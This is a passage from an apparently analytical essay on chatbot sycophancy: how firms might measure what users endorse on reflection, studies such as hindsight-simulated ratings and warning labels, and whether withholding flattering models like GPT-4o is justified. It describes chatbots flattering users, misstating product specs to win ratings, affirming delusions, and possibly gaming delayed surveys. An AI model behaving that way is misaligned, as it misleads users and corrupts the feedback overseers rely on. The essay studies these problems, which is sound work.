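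But disregarding such approval altogether would be dangerous. If complaints are treated as evidence of harm and satisfaction as evidence of manipulation, nothing users say can count in a chatbot's favour. Influence alone can't disqualify a judge, since five minutes with a stranger also changed what people wanted, and so do friends, teachers and therapists. The critics have their own histories, and may never have needed the kind of comfort they consider worthless. If Nina's sister really had belittled her for years, her relatives might well say that a chatbot had turned her against the family, and a rule that discounted the opinions of influenced users would favour their account over hers.

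Looking at how Nina came to her view is more reasonable. Her approval deserves more weight if it doesn't depend on believing that the chatbot was impartial, if she has heard why her sister stayed away, and if she would accept the way her opinion changed once she understood it. Even this doesn't fully solve the problem, because after three months of hearing that her sister always has an excuse, Nina may learn about the lost job and see it as another excuse.

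## Can a firm measure reflective interest?

No firm can look into every quarrel its users describe, so it will rarely know what someone in Nina's position is missing. But it can get closer to users' considered judgement than it would by relying on a thumbs-up. It can ask people days later or once they know how things turned out, or ask whether their time was well spent. It can also let them choose in advance, or tell them before they choose how it tuned the model.

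### Asking again later

The simplest change is to ask the same question twice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE that does this for people using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. When a conversation falls into one of nine topics on which people often act, such as shopping, travel or relationships, a pop-up asks the user to rate it for trust, accuracy, relevance and other qualities. The extension then checks the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic and compares its wording with the conversation:

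similarity = number of words that appear in both ÷ number of words that appear in either

If the similarity is above 0.5, the extension shows the user the old conversation and asks for new ratings. Someone who had asked for help planning a trip might see this second pop-up when the booking confirmation arrives.

The method's first results come from eight people over two weeks. They rated 71 of their 182 recorded conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another raised their ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

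Trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant overall change (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time even if nothing had changed. The trial shows that the method can work, but it reveals little about how often people change their minds, and it did not test flattery.

An email trigger also works better for hotel bookings, which produce confirmation messages, than for quarrels like the one between Nina and her sister. Homework made up 69% of the conversations BITE recorded, and relationships came up rarely. Answering the questions can also change people's views. One participant said that answering them repeatedly had made the chatbot's overly affirming manner more noticeable. That may be the kind of reflection a firm wants to measure, but it makes participants less like other users.

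Delaying the question doesn't help if users learn nothing in the meantime. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a novice who had a mistaken theory about a programming problem. The less sycophantic of two chatbots corrected it, but the novice ignored the correction and, still believing the theory, rated that chatbot as unreliable. The novice would probably have given the same rating a month later unless they had discovered the mistake.

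### Asking once the outcome is known

People who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction more optimistic without improving the outcome. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

In the main example, a customer at a shop needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models. Only the chatbot has access to the specifications. The customer then buys one or leaves. In ordinary training, the evaluator rates the chatbot at this point. In RLHS, a language model first simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the new television isn't 8K, and then the evaluator rates the chatbot.

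In one case, none of the televisions was 8K, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two were. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none were. The researchers then tested both kinds of training with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
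|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The value of the outcome is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable item was available for $1,000 scores 0.8. A firm that looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between two chatbots that served their customers very differently.

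However, people took part only in the test. During training, another language model played both the customer and the evaluator. The experiment also gave people a clear requirement that a television either met or didn't, whereas Nina may not know what she wants from her sister. Training on shopping did little to reduce sycophancy elsewhere. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667.

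Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, because the chatbot's claims about a television can't change whether the simulated television is 8K. This is true if the simulation's errors are unrelated to the advice. But if the simulating model were also biased towards the user, it might predict that Nina's sister would apologise whenever Nina demanded an apology. Hindsight ratings would then reward the same flattering advice as immediate ratings do.

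People may know how a choice turned out without knowing whether another would have been better. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that people judge an action by how close it comes to the best alternative, not just by its result. In the shopping experiment, buyers learned whether their television met the requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have met it too. Similarly, Nina could be content with a quiet month because she doesn't know that one phone call would have ended the quarrel.

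### Asking whether the time was well spent

Social media companies have long asked users about their experience as a whole. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) gives the example of YouTube asking people to rate their experience that day. Some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one, which misses anyone who left for good. In a two-month experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers altered people's feeds and surveyed them every week. They found they could reduce toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

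A weekly question about a chatbot usefully covers the habit of using it, not just the most pleasing reply. But one answer, like a price for a month's use, combines the conversations a person values with those they wish they had skipped. Asking about particular items avoids this problem, and several platforms reported that predicted answers to at least one such survey correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such correlation, and the results depended on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention.

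The best public comparison of what people engage with and what they say they want comes from Twitter. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

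Overall, users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a longer visit did not mean that people wanted more of the political content. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a later study of the renamed platform, offers a possible explanation. People may reply to posts to argue with them, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation directly.

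Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring for each person. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other.

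The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. A larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that people would have welcomed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed no longer favoured the reader's own side. Even so, the earlier bias is relevant to flattery, because a firm that asked users which replies they wanted more of might get fewer attempts to prolong the conversation but more agreement. People can sincerely want to hear from those who agree with them.

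### Choosing in advance, with fuller information

A firm can also let people make choices that take effect later, as commitment devices do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* includes a simpler version. Before most tasks, participants said whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that task or save the conversation for a later one, and a few of these choices took effect. People tended to ask for conversations they later rated as more useful and enjoyable. They asked more often on tasks with a right answer and less often on moral ones.

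People can therefore predict to some extent when a chatbot will help them, at least a few minutes ahead. Choosing for next month is harder, and the product may already have influenced the choice. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, Shi and colleagues found that people who had shared problems or sought support in their conversations were more likely to prefer AI for personal issues afterwards, even after accounting for their initial preference. Using the chatbot this way may have strengthened their preference, or they may have confided in it because they already found it helpful.

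People also need to understand their options to make a good advance choice, so a firm could first explain how it tuned the model. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a brief version of such an explanation in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first banner only identified the chatbot as AI and had no detectable effect. The second carried a warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. The third carried the same warning, plus a statement that this behavior had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

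Both explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not make people feel less understood. They had no clear effect on how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, though the experiment can't rule out small effects. A firm that gives such a warning before asking people which chatbot they want will get a better-informed answer. But if it asks whether the chatbot helped them see the quarrel clearly, they may be relying on a judgement of the quarrel that the warning did not correct.

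*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates their beliefs perfectly. In the model, knowing that the chatbot may be sycophantic makes the user less likely to become confident in something false, but doesn't remove the risk.

More specific information might work better than a banner. A firm could retell Nina's story from her sister's side, give it to the same chatbot, and show Nina both replies. If the chatbot sided with whichever sister was telling the story, Nina would have direct evidence that it wasn't impartial. Nobody appears to have tested this as a way of measuring what people want.

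### When people misreport what they want

An experiment on email suggests that firms should watch users more and ask them less, though the evidence so far might suggest the opposite. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, wrote 16 scenarios in which someone had to answer an email, varying the urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have AI draft the reply. Afterwards, they ranked the four factors by importance.

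People ranked urgency first, but it had no correlation with their choices. Effort was the only factor with a statistically significant correlation (0.60). The researchers then predicted the choices using different weights for the four factors. Weights based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves.

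The researchers overstate this result by calling it a complete inversion. People gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so effort was a close second. The researchers also probably tested the best-performing weights on the same choices they had used to derive them, which would have given those weights an advantage. The choices were hypothetical, so the experiment compared one kind of answer with another and did not test either against behaviour.

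Urgency came up in 20% of the reasons people gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. This is probably because people remember urgent emails as stressful, and because needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Both explanations apply to chatbots too, so what users say on reflection can be tidier than the reasons they gave at the time without being more accurate.

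Preferring honesty to flattery is the respectable answer, so a firm that asks people to rank honesty against warmth may learn mostly which quality they think they ought to value. The participants in the email experiment were wrong about why they wanted help, but they may still have been right about when they wanted it. Having people choose between two models they have used is therefore safer than asking which qualities they value and building a model from the answers. If people have to keep using the model they pick, they also have a reason not to choose just to look good.

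### Who answers, and what a model can learn

People who reply to a survey weeks after using a chatbot may differ from those who don't. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are glad they used it and 400 are not. If 30% of the glad users reply and 10% of the others do, the firm receives 180 favourable answers and 40 unfavourable ones. It would conclude that 82% of users are glad, when the true figure is 60%. Paying people to reply reduces this problem, particularly if the firm also pays those who have stopped using the product.

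A firm that rewards a model for good delayed ratings also risks teaching it to improve the ratings without improving the advice, much as earlier models learned to say goodbye to collect hearts. The model might tell Nina that her sister's silence proves the advice was right, or remind her how far she has come just before a survey is due. In RLHS, the customer learns about the television from a simulation that the chatbot can't influence. But Nina may talk to the chatbot every night between the advice and the survey, so it can help shape her account of what happened.

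A firm can reduce this risk by keeping delayed judgements out of training and using them only to decide whether to release a model. It can also vary the timing and wording of the questions. Neither step removes the risk entirely, because release decisions still select for whatever scores well, as they do with A/B tests. In some cases the firm also needs to check the facts, as it does with regret.

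### A worked release test

A firm can combine these ideas into one test before a release. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose the firm recruits 100 users and lets each try a flattering model and a candid one, without labels and in random order. At the end of the session, 68 choose the flattering model and 32 choose the candid one.

For the next four weeks, participants alternate between the two models each week so that they spend equal time with each. The firm then explains how it tuned each model and how often each agreed with people who were wrong. It also asks participants to find out what they can about how the advice turned out. Finally, they choose again, and each gets their chosen model for the following month.

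| Result | Chose flattering both times | Switched to candid | Switched to flattering | Chose candid both times | No second answer | Flattering at four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60 | 8 | 7 | 25 | 0 | 67 |
| Reversed | 24 | 44 | 4 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Split | 41 | 27 | 11 | 21 | 0 | 52 |
| Incomplete | 38 | 10 | 4 | 18 | 30 | 42 of 70 |

A firm that stopped after the session would have seen the same 68 to 32 in every row. To interpret the later choices, it needs to allow for chance:

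margin of error = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of people)

In the steady result, 67% choose the flattering model, give or take 9 points, so a majority of similar users would probably still choose it, which supports a release. The reversed result counts against one, because only 28% still want the flattering model, give or take 9 points. The split result is inconclusive, because the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

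Of the 70 people who answered, 42 (60%) chose the flattering model, but the 30 missing people could reverse that majority. The flattering model's share of all 100 could be anywhere from 42%, if all 30 would have chosen the candid model, to 72%, if all 30 would have chosen the flattering one. The firm should find more of the missing people before it decides.

After a reversal, the firm would also want to know why people switched. It could repeat the test with another 100 users but tell them nothing before the second choice. If 62 of them still chose the flattering model, the information probably caused most of the reversal, which suggests that people had misunderstood what they were choosing. If only 30 did, people were switching without being told anything, perhaps because the model's appeal had faded, as the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

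The firm also needs to test the wording of its explanation, because there may be no neutral way to describe flattery. It could tell half of a larger group that the model "is more supportive" and the other half that it "often agrees with people who are wrong". If 65% of the first half and 30% of the second chose the flattering model, the result would depend on the description, and adding more participants would not settle which model users would endorse on reflection.

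Even a steady result would provide little evidence about rare harms. If the flattering model seriously misled one user in 1,000, there would be only about a 10% chance that the 100 included even one such person.

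## When would a firm be justified in withholding a flattering model that its users prefer?

In the reversed result of that invented test, 28 of the 100 users still wanted the flattering model after four weeks of use and a full explanation. A firm that withheld the model would be overruling those 28 users, and would need a better reason than the majority's change of mind. OpenAI has made similar decisions. It withdrew the HH update in April 2025 after a few days, and between August 2025 and February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back and then retired it.

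### What the companies say they aim for

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention, and that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that it had worked. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help people weigh decisions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than give them an answer. To test its conduct, OpenAI proposed asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This is a humane standard, but it relies on the judgement of someone who cares about the user, and the user may disagree. For example, a son might cancel his subscription because his chatbot had become more candid, even if his mother was relieved by the change.

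OpenAI also argued that its goals match its users', because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe long term. If helping people were always the best way to keep them, no firm would lose money by withholding a flattering model. But HH reportedly did well at bringing users back each day, which suggests that withholding such a model would sometimes lose a firm money.

In the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), "Don't be sycophantic" was a user-level rule, which users could override by explicitly asking. Nobody could override the root rules, which covered matters such as helping to build weapons. By default, the model would tell a user who wanted an opinion on a haiku that the poem didn't follow the usual 5-7-5 pattern, but it could give only praise if the user asked for that.

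The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models still should not tell people what they seem to want to hear, and that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

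*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on reflective interest from the new Model Spec. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that works only for immediate approval, but also against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

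Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what the model should do in hard cases. The angry email seems to be one of them, since few people would mind being asked whether they want to wait. A harder case is someone who has heard the warning, thought about it and still wants the flattery.

Anthropic's standard refers to reflection even more directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", and gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. It also says that Claude should avoid sycophancy, treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend for what the friendship gives them, not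 out of compulsion.

Claude can avoid imposing its own idea of a good life by drawing on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. Askell and colleagues say that people often see flattery as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell adds that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". This common wisdom about friendship usually agrees with what users endorse on reflection, but the two can conflict when someone has thought carefully and still wants to rely on a chatbot that flatters them.

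Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models fully meet their own company's standards. According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow the new Model Spec. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Better training might reduce these figures, but managers would still have to decide which models to offer. The passages about reflection do not address that decision, because they concern how a model should reply. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its goal is to benefit humanity, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

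### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI restored the model only for those customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice.

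OpenAI said it had brought the model back because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. By January it considered the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 good enough replacements. It also cited low demand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day.

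The 0.1% share is small, but it understates demand among people who could choose the model. From August, only paying customers could select GPT-4o, while the share seems to be of everyone who uses ChatGPT. If one user in 20 paid, it would be 2% of those who had the option. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure also doesn't show how much each of them would lose.

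Users gave different reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. Some said it suited their work, which is the reason OpenAI emphasised. Others said in August that they had lost a friend, and The Decoder reports that some had grown attached to a model known for pleasing people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users set out to build their own replacements before the final retirement, and quotes a psychologist who attributes the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones". This may explain why the attachment is strong, but it doesn't show that the attachment is a mistake, because people also enjoy talking to friends who are good for them. All these accounts come from people who spoke up or from a company with an interest in how the protest looked, so they can't show how common each reason was.

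OpenAI had grounds to remove GPT-4o to protect users. Three days before it first removed the model, it admitted that GPT-4o had, in rare cases, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. When it retired the model for good, it cited low use and better replacements. Someone who had relied on GPT-4o every evening could reasonably wonder whether the company was protecting them, saving money or both.

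### The case for letting users have it

OpenAI has appealed to something like consumer sovereignty, the view that users' choices should determine what firms produce. In the 2025 Model Spec, it gave developers wide latitude because it trusted that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would be less competitive in an open market. Competition also makes withholding a flattering model less useful. If users switch to a rival that offers one, they may end up with a company that takes less care, and the first firm will have lost customers without protecting anyone.

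Some users would leave, but many keep whatever default a product gives them, so a firm can still affect those users by making its default more candid. A rival's willingness to sell something also doesn't settle whether a firm should sell it.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument against protecting adults from themselves. He held that society may use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He argued that people care more about their own lives than outsiders do and know their circumstances better, and that outsiders who interfere in private conduct will probably do it wrongly and in the wrong place. He also believed that people develop judgement by making choices, much as they develop a muscle by using it.

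This argument is strong when the outsider is a product manager looking at averages. A man who hasn't worked for a year may know that exaggerated praise gets him to send off another job application. If the manager removes it because most users would be better off with less, the man loses something that helped him and the chance to learn for himself when to discount it.

But Mill was less sure about people who profit from others' weaknesses. He thought adults should be free to gamble, but found it harder to say whether someone should be free to run a gambling house, since the owner gains by encouraging what may be bad for the customers. A firm that trains a model on users' approval is more like the owner than the gambler, so users' freedom to seek flattery doesn't give the firm an equal claim to promote it.

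Flattery also has benefits. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better after their conversations, and some Reddit users said that such support had helped them through trauma or isolation. A firm that withdraws the model takes this away from people who may have few other sources of comfort. The firm may be able to preserve much of the benefit by offering a warm model that still validates users but gives them balanced facts. That won't satisfy everyone, because what some users value is being told that they were right and their sister was wrong.

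The firm's own motives are another reason for suspicion. Running old models takes computing power and staff time, and a firm may fear lawsuits from people whom a model has harmed. It may be tempted to present cost-cutting as care for users. Self-interest doesn't make a good reason bad, since a restaurant that stops serving spoiled fish to avoid a lawsuit is still right to stop. But the firm gathers and interprets most of the evidence, and it has an incentive to look harder for harm in a model it wants to retire than in one that brings in subscribers.

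### The case for withholding it

The philosopher Joel Feinberg shared much of Mill's opposition to paternalism, but thought that whether interference was justified depended on how voluntary the person's choice was. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he rejected hard paternalism, which overrides an informed and voluntary choice. He accepted soft paternalism, which stops people from harming themselves when their choice is substantially non-voluntary, or temporarily, until it is clear whether the choice is voluntary.

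Mill had already described such a case, in which someone is about to cross a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill thought the officer may pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and there is time to talk, he thought the officer should warn them and let them decide.

Flattery is a hidden defect that can make a chatbot seem more reliable. A person who asks about a business plan may get an inflated view of the plan and, because the reply sounds balanced, of the chatbot's judgment too. Someone who returns to the chatbot because it seems objective does so voluntarily in the sense that nobody forces them, but they are missing an important fact, which is that it flatters them.

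However, almost every choice rests on some ignorance. People marry and change careers without knowing facts that might have changed their minds. If any missing fact were enough to override a choice, soft paternalism would permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does. A firm should therefore have to identify a particular error and show that it affected the choice. Feinberg also required choices to be more voluntary when their consequences were graver or harder to reverse. By that standard, a firm could let people use a chatbot that overpraises their poems, but would have good reason to step in when the same chatbot praises someone's decision to stop taking prescribed medicine.

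Some users would also prefer not to have the flattering option at all, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation. A firm that blocks the flattering model at their request serves their wishes. This is a reason to offer users that choice, but it doesn't justify withholding the model from people who haven't asked.

Harm to others is an older and less controversial reason to interfere, and Mill accepted it. If flattery makes people less willing to repair a damaged relationship, as the earlier experiments suggest, it may harm someone who never opened the app, such as Nina's sister. But friends take sides too, and the effect in live chats was modest even compared with a deliberately harsh chatbot. That justifies more care with advice about conflicts, but not removing a model that most people use for other things. The case is much stronger if a model confirms someone's false belief that a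 relative is plotting against them.

A seller also has a duty not to deceive its customers, whatever they prefer. A firm that knows its model praises weak ideas and still presents that praise as honest is misleading people, even if no employee wrote it. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ruled out white lies by default. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, and the model should not promise that she will.

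This argument is harder to apply to users who know that the model flatters them. Honest labelling might remove the deception without preventing false beliefs. In the earlier experiment, explicit warnings lowered trust without clearly changing how people judged their own quarrels. A person may therefore agree to flattery and still come away with false beliefs because of it. Such beliefs do little harm when they are brief and nobody acts on them, as is often the case with praise for a poem, but a user may remortgage the house because a chatbot praised the plan.

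### Whether refusing to sell is paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in a widely used definition, calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's freedom, without their consent, for their own good. A baker who stops making cream cakes because she is tired of them is not being paternalistic. If she stops because she thinks her customers eat too much, she is acting for their good, but it is doubtful that she is interfering with their freedom, because they had no right to her cakes and can go to another bakery.

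The philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a broader account in 2000. On her view, even a refusal to help can be paternalistic if a person refuses because they think they know better about something that is properly the other person's decision. The baker's customers may feel insulted for this reason. Her account seems closer to attached users' objection when a company decides that a model they love is bad for them. But a paternalistic refusal is usually easier to justify than coercion, because people keep their other options.

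In GPT-4o's case, those options were limited. Another company could offer a warm chatbot, but not the one a user had talked to for more than a year. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, which developers use to build products on its models, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A user with some technical skill could keep talking to a version of it, but for everyone else the retirement was much closer to a complete removal. The users with that skill were not necessarily those who needed the model most or those it harmed least.

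A firm has further duties when users have come to depend on its model. A doctor may decline to prescribe a sedative, but one who has prescribed it for two years can't stop abruptly. The patient now needs a plan for coming off it, and the doctor is partly responsible for that need. Although a chatbot company doesn't prescribe its model, it may have contributed to users' dependence by encouraging them to return every day and giving the model a memory of their lives. If it withdraws the model, it should give them time to adjust, let them keep their conversations and offer a replacement it has tested with similar users.

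Users' dependence on a model doesn't oblige the firm to supply it forever. If the attachment is crowding out the rest of someone's life, keeping the model available longer may make its eventual loss worse. Dependence therefore affects how a firm should withdraw a model more than whether it may do so. By this standard, OpenAI handled the retirement in February better than the removal in August, though two weeks is short notice for someone who thinks they are losing a friend.

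### A test for withholding

A firm that wants to withhold a flattering model from adults for their own sake should be able to meet five conditions.

1. It has evidence that users' later judgement of the model differs from their choice of it.
2. The difference comes from something that users would reject if they knew about it.
3. A notice, a different default or some added friction would not deal with the problem well enough.
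4. It publishes its reasons and the evidence for them.
5. It applies the same standard when restraint costs it money.

Under the first condition, a firm may not act on a guess about what people would think. OpenAI already sets this rule for its models, and the condition applies it to the company's managers. A release test like the one described earlier could provide the evidence, especially if users had time to see how the advice turned out.

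The second condition is necessary because people change their minds for ordinary reasons. If they tire of a model's jokes after a month, they can switch models, and the firm has no reason to decide for them. But if they switch when they learn the model agrees with whoever is talking, their original choice rested on a mistake that matters to them. Someone who learns the same fact and doesn't mind has endorsed the choice, at least in that respect.

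The third condition owes most to an idea called asymmetric paternalism. In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer and four colleagues proposed favouring policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and cost others little. They suggested adopting a policy if

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, C is the cost to each of the others, I is the cost per user of carrying out the policy, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits per user.

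Suppose a flattering model seriously misleads one user in ten. The firm could withdraw it, or it could make a candid model the default and keep the flattering one as a clearly labeled option in the settings.

| | B | C | I | ΔΠ | Net benefit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 50 | 8 | 1 | −2 | −5.2 |
| Candid default, labelled option | 30 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.05 |

Withdrawing the flattering model helps each misled user more than offering it as a labelled option, but it also takes something worthwhile from the other nine. The labelled option is the better policy here because people who want the flattery can still get it.

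The result depends on whether labelling, the milder remedy, works. Suppose withdrawal would spare each misled user a loss of 150, while the label's benefit is only 10. Withdrawal then has a net benefit of 4.8 per user, while the labelled option has a net loss of 0.95. Given the experiment on warnings, a label this ineffective is a serious possibility. Before withdrawing the model, a firm could try something stronger than a label, such as a day's wait before the flattering version switches on, or a setting that turns it off whenever someone asks about medicine or money.

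The formula should not be the whole test, for two reasons. It counts a firm's lost profit as a cost even if the profit came from users' mistakes. It also adds up gains and losses across people, so a large enough gain for some can outweigh any loss to others. Mill would not have accepted such a gain as a reason to overrule people who had made no mistake.

The fourth condition, publishing the reasons, lets users dispute them. Users may point out that the firm tested the wrong people or overlooked a use that matters to them. Publication also makes it harder for the firm to present a cost-cutting decision as protecting users, because outsiders can compare the stated reason with the evidence.

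The fifth condition is credibility. Users have little reason to believe a firm that finds flattery harmful only in models it was going to retire anyway. Its decision may still be right, but it would show its sincerity better by changing a popular and profitable model for the same reason. This is difficult for a firm whose staff have targets for daily users, as OpenAI's did in October 2025.

If a model appears to be encouraging people to hurt themselves, a firm shouldn't wait four weeks for a release test. Feinberg's account allows a temporary intervention to find out whether people understand what they are doing. The firm can therefore pause the model first and gather the evidence afterwards, provided it then either meets the conditions for withholding it or restores it.

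The firm still has duties to third parties and a duty not to deceive. It may have to change a model that endangers other people even if its users would endorse the model on reflection. It also has to stop presenting flattery as honest assessment, even if it keeps offering it.

### The April update and a devoted user

The test leads to different conclusions about the HH update and about the retirement of GPT-4o for someone long attached to it. Suppose Ruth, a widow of 58, pays for ChatGPT and has talked to GPT-4o most evenings for more than a year. She has read about sycophancy and knows GPT-4o would praise almost anyone. She used a newer model for a month, then went back to GPT-4o. Her conversations with it got her writing again, and she sees her friends as often as before.

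| Condition | HH, April 2025 | Ruth and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Later judgement differs from choice | Not measured; many complaints within days | No sign of it |
| Cause that users would reject | Probably, for those who took flattery for candour | No, she knows and accepts it |
| No milder remedy | None ready within days; an opt-in version was possible later | Several, including access for existing subscribers |
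| Public reasons | Yes, in detail | Yes, but about usage and newer models |
| Equal force when costly | Some evidence, since HH had reportedly raised daily returns | No evidence, since few people used the model |

On a strict reading, OpenAI did not meet the first condition in April 2025. It had received many complaints about HH and had an A/B test that favoured it, but had not measured what most users would think of the model a month later. The rollback was still justified. Users had not asked for HH, and OpenAI had made it their default model without giving them a choice. They had used it for only a few days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. Reports that it was fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions were a good reason to pause it immediately, and OpenAI had already said publicly that its models should not be sycophantic.

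Never offering something like HH, even to people who ask for it, is harder to justify. In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, and said users should have more control over how it behaves. A labelled, optional version would fit that commitment. To rule it out for users' own sake, the company would need the evidence it lacked in April.

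OpenAI would fail the test if it claimed to be protecting Ruth. She has compared the alternatives and knows about the flattery, and her life doesn't seem to be getting narrower. A year of conversations may have shaped her opinion of them, which is a reason to look more closely, perhaps by asking her to spend another few weeks without GPT-4o and then choose again. If she still chose it, anyone who kept objecting that the chatbot had influenced her would start to seem unwilling to accept any choice except giving it up.

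OpenAI could still retire the model for ordinary business reasons. No firm has to maintain a product indefinitely because Ruth and a small share of its other customers prefer it. If OpenAI does retire the model for those reasons, it should say so, give Ruth enough notice and help her switch to another model.

Suppose another subscriber, Daniel, believes that GPT-4o has chosen him for a secret mission. Its replies affirm this belief, and he has stopped taking his medicine. He wants to keep GPT-4o as much as Ruth does, but his choice depends on a delusion that the model reinforces. Feinberg's argument clearly supports intervening in his case. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was developing tools to detect signs of mental or emotional distress. If the tools work well enough, the firm can move Daniel to a safer model and let Ruth keep GPT-4o.

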